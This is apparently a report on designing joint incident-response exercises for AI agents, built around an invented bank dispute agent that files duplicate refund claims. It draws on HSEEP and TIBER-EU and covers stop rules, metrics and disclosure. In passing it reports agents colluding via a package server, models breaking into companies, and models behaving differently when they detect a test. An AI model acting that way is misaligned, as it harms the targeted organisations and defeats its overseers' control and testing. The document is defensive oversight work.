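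The G7 held an earlier exercise in April 2024, in which 23 financial authorities and some private companies rehearsed their response to a large cyberattack on financial markets in all the member countries, as InfoCom's *Κυβερνοάμυνα* (2024) reports. It built on previous simulations and workshops and aimed mainly to improve how the authorities communicate and coordinate. The authorities therefore have some practice together, and the new exercises mainly add AI to the scenario. An attack on a shared AI supplier would be the most relevant scenario for the bank, because it could disable many banks' dispute agents on the same day. Neither report mentions AI developers or cloud providers among the likely participants.

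The Bank of England's Financial Stability Report of November 2026 covers a stress test of operational resilience planned for 2027, which will examine whether important services can keep running through a disruption. A deputy governor said in October that the Bank was working with commercial banks on ways to recover from severe cyberattacks, because they could no longer assume that their defences would hold against attackers with AI. The test would be directly relevant to the dispute agent only if the scenario included the companies that supply banks with AI.

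AI companies also hold exercises in private. OpenAI told Axios that its teams work through a range of possible scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan. The report also describes executives at several AI companies planning for the public and political revolt that might follow a disaster, and putting much of their effort into educating members of Congress. This planning could help a company survive an incident politically, but it would not help a customer shut down a faulty agent.

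### What older exercises suggest

Companies in other industries have rehearsed together for much longer. The North American power sector has held an exercise called GridEx every two years since 2011. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid, runs it through its centre for sharing security information. For two days, staff at power companies and government agencies respond from their own workplaces to simulated cyber and physical attacks. Senior executives and officials hold a separate tabletop discussion about decisions only they can make. The 2023 exercise involved roughly 250 organisations.

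GridEx goes further than the AI tabletops because many participants do their own jobs, with their own colleagues and contact lists, while messages about invented damage keep arriving. The actual grid operates normally throughout. An exercise for the dispute agent could work the same way, with staff from the bank, the developer and the card network at their usual desks. GridEx also shows that competing companies will rehearse together regularly when they depend on the same network.

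Its reports have repeatedly recommended better emergency communications. Power companies need telephones and data links to restore electricity, and telecoms companies need electricity to keep those links running, so neither industry can solve the problem alone. The recommendation may recur because progress on an expensive problem is slow, or because the exercises keep rediscovering a weakness that nobody has fixed. Only a record of what each organisation did after the previous exercise would show which.

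In a more encouraging case, the Bank of England's 2022 cyber stress test had firms work through an imagined incident that corrupted the data behind everyday payments. The Bank had said that firms should be able to complete payments on the day they were due. After the test, its Financial Policy Committee recognised that meeting this deadline could sometimes do more harm than missing it, because a firm that hurries to resume payments may spread the corrupted data to others.

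The test therefore exposed a weakness in the target itself without touching a live payment system. The same conflict could arise with the dispute agent. The cloud provider's target is to restart the agent as quickly as possible, but the agent may file claims twice if it restarts before anyone has checked which ones it already filed. If the parties discussed a restart in detail, somebody from the card network might point this out, and they might then decide to restart the agent ten minutes later, with a complete list of open claims.

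Health services have the largest body of research on whether exercises improve an organisation's response, but it is weaker than one might expect after decades of drills. *Effectiveness of Hospital Staff Mass-Casualty Incident Training Methods* (Hsu, Jenckes and colleagues, 2004) reviewed studies of how hospitals train staff for disasters with many casualties. Of 243 possibly relevant publications, 21 met the review's criteria. Seventeen of these examined disaster drills, four examined training with computers or other technology, and none examined tabletop exercises.

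The drills seemed to help staff learn the procedures and to expose problems with command, communications and the flow of patients. But most of the studies had serious limitations in design and evaluation, and they measured different things in different ways. The review found too little evidence to recommend any other form of training. It is more than twenty years old, so the absence of studies on tabletop exercises describes only the research of that time.

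Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues (2017) reviewed a wider range of health exercises in *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* and reached broadly similar conclusions. Participants tended to be better informed and more confident afterwards, and the exercises helped identify gaps in plans. There was much less evidence that the improvement lasted or helped in a real emergency.

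Many studies only question participants before and after an exercise. People who have just spent a day on an emergency plan will probably know more about it that evening, but they may also overestimate how ready they are. Without a comparable group that did not take part, researchers can't easily tell how much the exercise contributed and how much came from reading the plan beforehand. Disasters are also rare, so researchers can seldom compare organisations that rehearsed with similar ones that didn't.

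The evidence for the AI exercises is even weaker. CISA, ANSSI and RAND Europe report what participants discussed and recommended, but none reports a measured improvement in anyone's response. In Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Brian Donohue of Daylight Security makes a similar criticism of security tabletops, saying that companies often run one because they have heard it is a good idea and end up with no measurable outcome. It seems reasonable to believe that exercises find gaps in plans, because hospitals, power companies and ministries all report such gaps. There is much less evidence that exercises make an organisation better at handling the next incident.

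### What the script settles in advance

In a tabletop exercise, the AI system follows the script, so if the dispute agent is scripted to stop when the manager suspends it, it stops. Participants can discuss who should suspend the agent, but they cannot discover that a hundred claims in its queue will still go out, or that it would file them again after a restart, unless the writer of the scenario already suspected this.

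In the events at OpenAI, hundreds of supposedly separate agents used a package server to work together against another company. A scenario writer who proposed this in 2024 might well have been told it was unrealistic. Scenarios tend to resemble incidents that people have already seen or feared, and the French one combined two known types of attack. Such scenarios are still worth rehearsing because known attacks still succeed, but a developer can learn very little from them about what a new model will do.

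A facilitator also usually tells the players that something has gone wrong. In the incidents of 2026, much of the difficulty for OpenAI's on-call staff and for the companies that Anthropic's models had broken into was noticing that something was wrong. An exercise that begins with the announcement of an attack skips the step at which these organisations failed. Organisers can partly make up for this by giving the players ordinary logs with one worrying line in them, but the players know that they are in an exercise and will look harder than they normally would.

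The script also controls time. The French scenario unfolded over an afternoon, with its three phases marked at 2.30, 4 and 5 o'clock. Real attackers may leave much less time for discussion. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security company Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen login details an average of eight minutes after the first infection. The article describes a November 2026 alert in which CISA urged organisations to rehearse their response plans regularly and to designate people with the authority to contain an attack. A tabletop exercise can establish whether the bank has designated such a person, but testing whether she can suspend the dispute agent within eight minutes at three in the morning requires calling her at that hour.

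## How is a joint exercise designed and run?

A live exercise takes more planning than a tabletop exercise, but two established manuals cover most of it.

One is FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), a US guide to exercises for emergencies of all kinds. The other is the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which explains how to carry out Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming (TIBER-EU). In this method, skilled testers attack a financial firm's working systems to see how well it defends itself. The European Central Bank hosts the centre that maintains the method. EU law requires financial firms to undergo threat-led tests of this kind at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow, a financial regulation website.

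Neither manual was written with AI agents in mind. HSEEP is most useful for writing the script and coordinating several organisations, and TIBER-EU for deciding who may know about the exercise and preventing damage.

### A claim that could turn out to be false

"Test our readiness" is a poor aim for an exercise because almost any result will seem to meet it. HSEEP calls for objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, city staff must send a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a chemical spill, a deadline anyone can check with a watch.

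For the dispute agent, the bank and its partners could similarly claim that if the card network slows down on a busy evening, they will stop any duplicate claims within 30 minutes of the first one and reverse at least 95% of them within two hours. They should write these numbers down before the exercise, or they will be tempted to accept whatever result they get. The numbers should also reflect the harm. Thirty minutes makes sense if the network waits about that long before it moves money.

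Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, suggests a way to choose which claims to test. A company lists the assumptions behind its AI plans and gives each one an owner, a grade for the evidence and a condition that would make it false. An assumption is "tested" if a trial or an independent review supports it, and "asserted" if people have only stated it. If someone withholds the evidence, the grade is "unknown", which Janssen treats as a finding.

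Janssen designed the list for company boards and nobody has yet tested it in practice, but it would work well for planning an exercise. The four companies don't need to spend an evening retesting the agent's refund limit if the bank's own tests have shown that the agent stays within it, but they should press the suspend button if they only assume that it stops all claims.

A TIBER-EU test has no pass or fail, because the ECB wants firms to learn from it. This is a sensible way to treat the people who take part, but the bank deciding whether to put the agent into service needs to know which claims turned out to be false.

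### Who controls what, and who should take part

The planners next work out who can act when something goes wrong. Janssen would have them trace who can explain a decision, intervene, override the system, approve a change and repair the damage. For the dispute agent, several parties may be able to intervene. The bank's dispute manager can suspend the agent, the developer can withdraw the model, the cloud provider can shut down the servers, and the card network can refuse the bank's claims. These actions have different side effects. If the network refuses all the bank's claims, it also blocks those that human clerks file.

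The planners should record permission separately from technical ability. An engineer at the cloud provider may be able to stop a service with one command but be allowed to do so only when a particular customer contact asks. The planners should find out who that contact is and whether they work at night.

The participants should be the people who would respond in a real incident. If a night clerk at the bank would take the first call, the clerk should take part rather than the bank's head of AI. HSEEP recommends an extent-of-play agreement, in which each organisation commits in writing to how far it will take part. For the dispute agent, the card network might agree to provide a test system and two operations staff for three hours, but not to reveal its fraud rules.

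Some organisations will be missing, and the controllers who run the exercise can play them. Under HSEEP, controllers send messages on their behalf from a "simulation cell". They could easily play customers and shops, but they should not play the cloud provider's incident desk if the claim depends on how that desk behaves.

More parties also mean more work. The ECB advises firms to limit the number of parties in a joint test and to include only those that rely on substantially the same systems. One firm's team leads the test, but each firm assesses its own risks, and together they look for shared risks, such as a supplier whose failure could affect them all. The ECB also recommends that firms' contracts with suppliers include permission to test the suppliers' systems. A bank that doesn't check for this permission until the agent is nearly ready may find that its cloud contract forbids the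 exercise.

### From a loss scenario to a script

The scenario can come from the loss scenarios of an STPA, such as the restart that makes the agent file a claim twice. In TIBER-EU, an outside firm first studies who might attack the bank and how. The testers then carry out at least three scenarios, which between them threaten the availability of a service, the accuracy of its data and the confidentiality of its information. One scenario may depart from known threats.

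The range is worth copying, but an AI exercise needs a different balance, with no attacker in at least half of its scenarios. The dispute agent can file a claim twice without being attacked, and a bank that used only attack scenarios would miss problems caused by restarts, slow networks and overloaded staff.

The format depends on what the parties already know, and HSEEP recommends building up from simple exercises to complex ones. The bank could first hold a two-hour tabletop exercise to correct the map of who controls what. It could then run a drill, which tests a single function inside one organisation, to check that the manager can log in and suspend the agent. Bringing four companies together for a live exercise would make sense only after these two steps.

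The script for a live exercise is a timed list of events. According to HSEEP, each entry should give the time, sender, recipient, message, expected response and the objective it serves. In one entry for the bank, an actor playing a customer might call the night desk at 19:25 to say that two refunds are pending for one purchase. The expected response would be for the clerk to check with the card network.

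If the clerk doesn't check, the exercise could stall. HSEEP therefore includes contingency injects, which controllers use only when an important action doesn't happen. For example, two more customers might call with the same complaint. If people act earlier than scripted, controllers should write down the time and let them continue.

A real agent makes the exercise less predictable, because it may not file duplicates when the script requires them. Changing the agent's surroundings, for example by slowing the network, is better than telling it to misbehave. If the agent handles the change well, the parties have learnt something about it, and controllers can then file a few duplicates in its name to test the staff.

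### Who may know about the exercise

A TIBER-EU test is secret from most of the firm. The ECB separates the people involved into five groups:

| Group | What they do | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | A few people at the firm who plan the test and manage its risks | Everything |
| Blue team | The firm's other staff, and its suppliers' staff, who defend it as usual | Nothing until the attack is over |
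| Threat intelligence provider | An outside firm that studies likely attackers and helps to write scenarios | The scenarios and the target |
| Red team | The testers who carry out the attack | The scenarios and whatever help the control team gives them |
| Test manager | An official who checks that the test follows the rules | Everything, but does not run the test |

The most useful rule for AI exercises is to keep the control team separate from the blue team. If the dispute manager helps write the script, her response proves very little. Each organisation needs at least one person who knows about the exercise and hears about serious incidents early. Otherwise, someone at the card network might report the bank's practice claims to the police.

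A joint AI exercise also needs someone like the test manager, who can refuse to certify the test if the firm breaks the rules, for instance by warning its own staff. This person must work for none of the parties. The developer wants to sell the agent and the bank's project team wants to launch it, so neither should decide alone whether the exercise went well.

TIBER-EU also allows "leg-ups". If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it access to the next system so that the test can continue, and the help is recorded. The director can help staff in the same way. For example, if nobody can find the right telephone number, the director can supply it after a set time and see what happens next. The record matters later because a response is weaker if it needed help.

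The ECB's rule on test length carries over less easily to AI exercises. It requires at least 12 weeks of active testing, because attackers need time to find a way in. Preparation can take another six months, and the whole process may last more than a year. An exercise about a slow network needs one evening, although one about a patient attacker would still need weeks.

AI also adds a participant that should know as little as possible about the exercise, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. HSEEP advises organisers to mark exercise documents and messages clearly so that people don't mistake them for real ones. But the dispute agent reads customers' messages, and the word "exercise" at the top would reveal the test. Organisers can mark what people send one another and leave the agent's inputs unmarked, provided those inputs stay inside the test system.

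### Containment and stop rules

Before a TIBER-EU test, the firm checks that it has backups and can restore its systems. Its contracts with the testers forbid bribing or threatening employees, destroying equipment without permission and attacking systems outside the agreed scope. The control team may halt the test at any time if it fears damage. Afterwards, the testers remove their tools and the firm replaces any passwords they obtained.

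An AI agent needs physical or technical limits as well, because it can't sign a contract and may not follow its instructions. For the dispute exercise, the organisers should use invented customers, block every network address except the ones the agent needs, and give it login details that work only on the test systems. They should then test these limits themselves, starting by trying to load a public web page from the agent's machine.

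The emergency stop must be separate from the controls under test. The bank's suspend button may fail during the exercise, so the organisers can't rely on it to prevent harm. A cloud engineer who can disconnect the whole test environment would be a better safeguard. She should practise disconnecting it before the exercise starts.

The parties should also agree on stop rules that don't require much judgement late in the evening. For the dispute agent, these could be:

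- A claim reaches the real card network, or real customer data appears in the test.
- The agent contacts any address that isn't on the approved list.
- A real incident needs the staff or systems that the exercise is using.
- Any controller loses contact with the exercise director for more than five minutes.

Any of the four organisations should be able to stop the exercise alone, but all four should have to agree before it restarts. This will sometimes interrupt an exercise unnecessarily, but losing an hour does much less harm than issuing a real duplicate refund. HSEEP recommends appointing a safety controller for potentially dangerous exercises, and deciding in advance how to halt, postpone or cancel an exercise so that it never delays the response to a real emergency.

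### How realistic should it be?

TIBER-EU tests run on production systems, with the firm's actual settings, suppliers and habits. The ECB acknowledges that this could crash a critical system or lose data, so it sets strict requirements for the testers. It also suggests normally leaving three years between tests because of the cost.

A staging system is safer but may leave out the part that would fail in production. If claims in production pass through a queue but the bank's staging copy sends them straight to the card network, no exercise on the staging copy can reveal a fault in the queue. The parties should list every difference they know of between the two systems and treat each one as untested.

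Real staff can take part even in staging: the night clerk can answer her usual telephone, and the cloud provider's desk can follow its usual procedure for deciding whether to trust a caller. Once the agent has done well in staging, the bank could test it on the production system using a few of the bank's own accounts, with a limit of perhaps 20 claims of one pound each. That would test the real connections while putting £20 at risk.

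Deciding whether to warn staff raises a similar problem. If they know that the exercise starts at seven, they will be at their desks with the instructions open, and the time to detection will mean very little. If nobody knows, staff may shut down other services or alert the authorities. TIBER-EU handles this by placing informed people where they can intercept such reports, but this is harder to arrange across four companies.

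A reasonable compromise is to announce a two-week window without saying which evening the exercise will take place. Staff will be more alert than usual during the window, so they will probably still respond somewhat faster than they normally would. An unannounced test can be much smaller, such as a night call asking the manager to suspend a test copy of the agent.

If secrecy fails partway through a test, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) allows attackers and defenders to continue openly together, but only as a last resort and with the test manager's agreement. An AI exercise can do the same. If the clerk guesses after five minutes that it is an exercise, the organisers can no longer measure detection time, but they can still find out whether the suspend button works.

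### Observers and one clock

The organisers need records from both the agent and the other systems involved. Huo and colleagues recommend keeping the agent's full trajectory, which contains its reasoning, its use of tools and what the tools returned. An agent can fail without any error message, and the mistake may be visible only in this record. The trajectory covers only what the agent did and saw, so the organisers also need the card network's list of claims and the cloud provider's logs to check the agent's account and catch anything that happened without the agent's involvement.

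Observers record what people knew. A log can show that the manager pressed a button at 19:46, but not that she thought all claims had stopped. Each site should have an observer with a list of the actions to watch for. HSEEP allows one person to be both controller and observer when staff are short. Keeping the roles separate would be better at the busiest desk, because someone introducing events may miss the response.

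All the records must use the same clock. If the cloud provider's clock is two minutes fast, a restart in its log can seem to come after the duplicate it caused. The organisers can set every computer to one time source and have everyone log a test signal at the start. If one log shows the signal two minutes late, they can subtract two minutes from its other entries.

### What to measure

"They responded quickly" is no use for comparing two exercises. Each time needs a definite start and stop:

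| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | The first harmful action takes place | Someone records it as a fault in the system |
| Time to triage | Someone records the fault | Someone rates its severity and names a person to deal with it |
| Time until a person able to stop it is told | Someone records the fault | A person with both the means and the permission to stop the harm hears about it |
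| Time to stop | The first harmful action takes place | The last harmful action takes place |

Two further measures are shares:

*Share of actions reversed = harmful actions undone by the deadline ÷ all harmful actions*

*Share of fixes closed = fixes that passed a retest by their due date ÷ all fixes assigned*

Measuring the share of harmful actions reversed requires an independent count of those actions. Without one, the bank could find only 100 of 285 duplicates, reverse them all, and report 100%. The card network's list would give the correct total.

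Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes four measures for exercises about AI that developers use internally: time to triage, uptake of mitigations, how long a compromise lasts and the quality of disclosure. The paper borrows its approach from banking regulation, where supervisors look for risks that build up across many firms. Its scenarios include an insider who tries to steal data through a company's own AI agent. Mehta hasn't run the exercises and doesn't say when to start and stop timing.

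Three of these measures have close counterparts here. Time to triage is nearly the same in both settings. The length of a compromise resembles the time to stop, although an attacker can remain in a system without doing visible harm. Uptake of mitigations resembles the share of fixes closed, but a company can adopt a fix that doesn't work, so it is safer to count only fixes that pass a retest.

The parties could also score the quality of disclosure by checking whether the first warning to another organisation contains five facts: what happened, when it began, which records it affected, what the sender has already stopped, and who to call back.

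Mehta also warns that developers will try to improve their scores on safety measures without reducing the risk, and the same could happen here. A bank can shorten its time to detection by telling clerks to report every odd refund as a system fault, so observers should count false alarms too. One evening gives only one measurement of each duration, and detection that takes 13 minutes today could easily take 40 next month with a different clerk.

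### An invented exercise

The following exercise and its result are invented. They show how the procedure works, but they are not evidence that a joint exercise would find such a fault in practice.

The bank, the developer, the cloud provider and the card network want to test the claim about a slow evening. They connect their staging systems and load 600 invented disputes. Two clerks are on the bank's night desk, and the dispute manager is on call at home. The developer has an engineer on call, and the provider and the network have staff at their usual desks. All of these people know the exercise will take place within a two-week window, but not on which evening. Each company has one person on the control team, and an outside director runs the exercise.

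The planners worry most about a restart. After an earlier analysis, the developer changed the agent so that it checks the card network for existing claims before it files anything again. The planners included the slow network mainly to put the clerks under pressure.

| Time | Inject | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | 1. Controllers release 600 disputes about flights that an invented airline has cancelled | The agent writes ten claims a minute. They wait in the cloud provider's queue, which sends on five a minute |
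| 19:10 | 2. The provider restarts the agent | The agent checks with the network and files nothing twice |
| 19:20 | 3. The network starts taking 90 seconds to confirm each claim, instead of two | The first duplicate arrives at 19:21, and nobody notices |
| 19:25 | 4. An actor playing a customer reports two refunds for one flight | The clerk assumes that the customer complained twice |
| 19:32 | 5. Contingency: two more actors call with the same problem | At 19:34 the clerk records a system fault, and at 19:38 she rates it serious and assigns it to the manager. She tries the manager's daytime number first and reaches her at 19:44. The manager suspends the agent at 19:46 |
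| 19:52 | 6. An actor playing the airline reports duplicates dated after 19:46 | The manager assumes that the report is out of date. At 20:02 she calls the developer, and by 20:08 all four companies are on one call |
| 20:16 | 7. Contingency: the director allows the provider to accept the manager's instructions | The provider pauses the queue at 20:18, and the duplicates stop |
| 20:30 | 8. Controllers ask for a list of every duplicate | The bank and the network compare their records and start reversing claims |

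At 19:50, five duplicate claims are arriving every minute, but everything looks fine to each company. The manager's screen shows the agent as suspended, and the developer sees no activity from it. The provider sees a healthy queue delivering its messages, and the card network sees properly completed claims, each with a new reference number.

Three sensible rules have together caused duplicate claims. The provider's queue resends a claim if no confirmation arrives within 60 seconds, so that no claim gets lost. The developer's connecting software gives every message a new reference number as it leaves the queue. The card network rejects a claim only if it has already received one with the same number. The queue never resends a claim when confirmations take two seconds, but when they take 90, it sends every claim twice under different numbers and the network accepts both. The agent's new check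 doesn't help, because the agent has no part in sending the second copy.

The suspend button also does less than everyone believed. It stops the agent from writing new claims, but it doesn't stop the more than 200 already in the queue. The provider's engineer could pause the queue in seconds, but his rules allow this only if an authorised contact asks. The only contact listed works in the bank's billing office and went home at five.

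| Measure | Result | Did the director or controllers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | 13 minutes | Yes, with two extra calls |
| Time to triage | 4 minutes | No |
| Time until a person able to stop it is told | 42 minutes | Yes, by giving the manager authority |
| Time to stop | 57 minutes | Yes, as above |
| Facts in the bank's first warning to the developer | 3 of 5 | No |
| Share of actions reversed within two hours | 228 of 285, or 80% | No |

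The claim was false, since the parties needed 57 minutes instead of 30 and reversed 80% of the duplicates instead of 95%. They would probably have done worse without the help of inject 7, because the duplicates would have continued until someone found the billing contact or the queue ran out.

The third measure depends heavily on its definition. The clerk reached the manager ten minutes after recording the fault, and the bank might have reported ten minutes as its score. But the manager couldn't stop the claims, and 160 of the 285 duplicates arrived after she had suspended the agent.

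### The after-action report and the retest

People quickly forget what they knew at each moment, so the participants should discuss the evening's events before they go home. The written report can take longer. FEMA expects it to cover strengths, areas for improvement, how well people performed and what needs correcting. In the invented exercise, the strengths include the agent's behaviour after the restart. The report should record this because the next version of the agent might not behave the same way.

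TIBER-EU has a good method for reconstructing what happened. The attackers write their report within four weeks of the end of the attack. The defenders use it to write their own, setting out what they detected at each step and why the successful attacks worked. Both sides then go through the attack together. For the dispute agent, the controllers could hand over their timeline, and each company could add what it saw and believed at the time. The manager's mistaken belief that all claims had stopped would then appear beside the network's list of new arrivals.

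Janssen would let company managers correct factual errors in the report but not delete or rewrite findings, and would put their response in a separate document. If a company refuses access to something, the report should record the refusal. These rules are strict, but without them each of the four companies could remove or soften any finding that embarrasses it.

Every fix then needs an owner, a due date and a retest. Here are the five from the invented exercise, six weeks later:

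| Fix | Owner | Retest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give each claim one reference number when the agent writes it, and keep it every time the queue sends the claim | Developer | Slow the network again and count duplicates | Passed |
| Make the suspend button pause the queue as well | Bank and cloud provider | Suspend the agent with 200 claims waiting, and allow none through after one minute | Failed, claims continued for four minutes |
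| Add the dispute manager and her deputy to the provider's contact list | Bank | Call the provider at night and ask it to pause the test queue | Passed |
| Warn the bank when two claims concern the same purchase | Card network | File two such claims | Not ready, waiting for a software release |
| Tell clerks to call the manager's night number after a second similar complaint | Bank | Have actors call a different clerk without warning | Passed |

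Three of the five fixes are closed, or 60%. Counting completed tasks would have given 80%, because the bank and the provider had already marked the suspend button as repaired.

Most retests need only one or two companies, and the developer can repeat the first one hundreds of times overnight. The retests should also cover harm that the fixes could cause. A paused queue holds back genuine claims along with the duplicates, and some of the genuine claims have deadlines. So the bank needs to test how it restarts the queue, and whether the manager can see which customers will lose their refunds if she waits until morning.

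## Why would the parties take part, and what must they disclose?

The invented exercise took four companies an evening and left each with a written record of its mistakes. The bank would probably think this worthwhile, because its customers' money was at risk. The cloud provider might not, since its queue worked as designed and the duplicate refunds would have cost it very little.

Suppose taking part costs each company £50,000. The table shows the losses each could expect to avoid by taking part. All the figures are invented.

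| | Cost of taking part | Losses avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | £50,000 | £150,000 | £100,000 |
| Card network | £50,000 | £50,000 | £0 |
| Developer | £50,000 | £40,000 | −£10,000 |
| Cloud provider | £50,000 | £10,000 | −£40,000 |
| Other banks that use the same agent | £0 | £350,000 | £350,000 |

The exercise costs £200,000 and saves £600,000, but the developer and the cloud provider would both be better off staying out. The bank can persuade them to take part by paying them a total of £50,000, and it would still come out £50,000 ahead. But if the bank expected to avoid only £90,000 of losses, the four companies would be spending £200,000 to save £190,000, and no payments among them could make that worthwhile. The other banks would still save £350,000, but each would prefer that someone else pay for the exercise.

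Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that, for AI as a whole, the ability to keep functioning when something goes wrong is a public good, because everyone benefits from it while the costs fall on whoever slows down or keeps staff in reserve. Companies therefore invest too little in it. Mengesha adds that companies like to keep their intentions vague, since a written commitment to act at a certain threshold weakens their position with regulators and competitors. They also risk setting the threshold too low, so that false alarms damage their credibility, or too high, so that harm builds up unnoticed.

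Mengesha mainly considers disasters that could affect all of society. The argument is weaker for the bank, which would lose its own money and could share the costs through its existing contracts. It applies better to problems that hurt many deployers a little, such as ten banks overloading one telephone desk.

The parties may be deterred less by the expense of an exercise than by what it reveals. Before the exercise, the bank could honestly say it didn't know its agent might file claims twice. Afterwards it has a dated report of the fault, which customers who lose money can use against it if it launches the agent without a fix. The developer may have to delay a sale, and a rival could quote the findings to the next customer. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, warns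 that information sharing soon loses its value when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

A company can avoid a damaging report by not looking for faults, but it will then have to deal with any fault in service, when real customers are affected. Whether this leaves the company worse off depends on how likely a fault is and who would pay for the damage.

### Could companies file their plans instead?

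Mengesha proposes a less demanding form of cooperation, called a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans to identify gaps and overlaps. The scenarios could be public while the plans stayed restricted.

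Companies that filed good plans might get lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. They might also put up a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions they had set were met. This has an advantage over a fine for bad test results, because it penalizes companies for failing to act rather than for finding a fault. But it gives companies a reason to promise action only in extreme cases, so someone would have to check that the conditions were sensible.

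Part of the case for the registry comes from experiments on climate cooperation, in which players invested much less in preventing a catastrophe when they didn't know where the danger began. Mengesha suggests that uncertainty about what others will do has the same effect on AI companies. The comparison is rather loose, since the registry would reveal other companies' plans but not the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

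The faults in the invented exercise show how much filing could catch. The bank's plan would say that the dispute manager suspends the agent, and the cloud provider's plan would say that it pauses the queue when an authorised contact asks. Anyone who read both plans and asked who the contact was would learn that it was somebody in the billing office, so filing would catch this fault with very little effort.

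It would probably miss the problem with the suspend button. The bank believed the button stopped all claims, so its plan would have said so, and the other companies had no reason to disagree. The duplicates would be even harder to find on paper, because nobody would think to describe how the queue behaves when confirmations take 90 seconds. Even after the repair that failed its retest, the plans would have said the button worked.

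Mengesha accepts that even the smallest useful registry would need regular tabletop exercises as well as filed plans. Companies might file plans that they lack the ability or the intention to carry out, and readers might become falsely confident. The registry is so far only a proposal, but four companies could exchange plans and settle the easy contradictions before an exercise, without waiting for a public authority.

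### What each party has to reveal

An exercise requires much less disclosure than a full inspection. The dispute exercise would need roughly the following:

| Party | What it must reveal | What it can usually keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the agent numbers and retries claims, known faults, which version is running, who is on call | The model's parameters and training data, and how its safeguards work |
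| Bank | Refund limits, approval rules, staffing at night, who can suspend the agent | Real customers' records |
| Cloud provider | Rules for restarts, timeouts and resending, and whose instructions it accepts | Other customers' details and its total capacity |
| Card network | How it recognises duplicates, how long a reversal takes, which test claims it rejected | The rules it uses to detect fraud |

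The second column contains little that a competitor could use, although the bank may be embarrassed by its staffing and the developer by its list of known faults. The parties can also reveal information in stages. For example, the card network could explain how it recognises duplicates only after someone has raised the possibility of duplicates. That would protect the network, but the exercise could then miss faults that nobody has thought to ask about, which are the ones that most need a joint exercise.

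Security teams already use graded rules for sharing information. The Traffic Light Protocol, for example, has a red label that restricts information to the individual recipients and a clear label that lets anyone pass it on. In the dispute exercise, engineers from all four companies could see the provider's timeout rules, but only the bank and the independent director would see individual clerks' response times.

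Companies may also need limits on how others use what they learn. In March 2025, six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. They may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or planning for incidents. The Forum says the first year brought concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't describe them. Three of the six run large cloud services, so the agreement reaches some infrastructure providers, but it includes no banks or hospitals. Its categories fit a new way around a model's safeguards much better than they fit an operational fault, such as a queue that sends claims twice.

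The forum also advises against letting voluntary sharing trigger a duty to report to a regulator, because companies would then share less. An exercise agreement should set the disclosure rules before anyone finds a fault. A duplicate claim for an invented customer has harmed nobody, which is a good argument for keeping the full report private while the parties repair the fault. But if nine other banks already use the same agent with the same queue, their customers are in danger, and the agreement should require the developer to warn those banks promptly. The warning can describe the fault and the repair without naming the bank that found it.

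Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose something similar for government-led exercises in which experts try to tamper with advanced models. The detailed results would be classified so that attackers couldn't use them as a guide, and participating companies would receive anonymised lessons. They cite the precedent of Eligible Receiver, a classified 1997 US exercise in which a National Security Agency (NSA) team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and infrastructure. Its findings led to the creation of what became US Cyber Command. Secret results can therefore still lead to reform, at least when the people who see them have the power to act on them.

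Competition law is another concern, because rivals that meet to compare systems could also compare prices or launch dates. The risk is lower in the dispute exercise, where the four companies are mostly one another's suppliers and customers, but it would grow if ten banks or several developers took part. A written agenda, a ban on commercial topics and a lawyer in the room would help. Banerjee and Aarne say that existing US protections may not cover developers who share information about attacks such as tampering with training data, and they want an explicit legal exemption.

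### Who could be a neutral organiser?

A government agency is an obvious candidate, since it has no product to sell and can protect secrets. But companies also have to believe that it will use the findings only for safety. In the United States, Anthropic has some reason to doubt this. According to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*, a federal court ruled that the government violated the company's free speech and due process rights by labelling it a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. The government may appeal, and a second court has declined to suspend the label while it hears a related case.

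A developer in a similar dispute might hesitate to give the government a list of its product's faults. The ten principles for government review from the Ethical Tech Project (2026), a non-profit, include keeping security reviews separate from "unrelated leverage".

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres as independent assessors of the government's standards for advanced AI. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers. They could also organise joint exercises, but because they depend on government sponsors, they would reassure a company worried about its rivals more than one worried about the government. For a single bank's dispute agent, a private firm that all four companies pay equally would probably be good enough.

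### What early access tests

Developers sometimes give a new model to a few chosen organisations before releasing it more widely, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model in April 2026. If the model is good at finding software weaknesses, these partners can use it to repair their own systems before attackers get similar help. This early access is the closest existing arrangement to a joint exercise before release, because outside organisations work with the actual model while the developer can still change its plans.

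*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump issued on 2 June, gives the US government a role in this process by directing agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA decides this using a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

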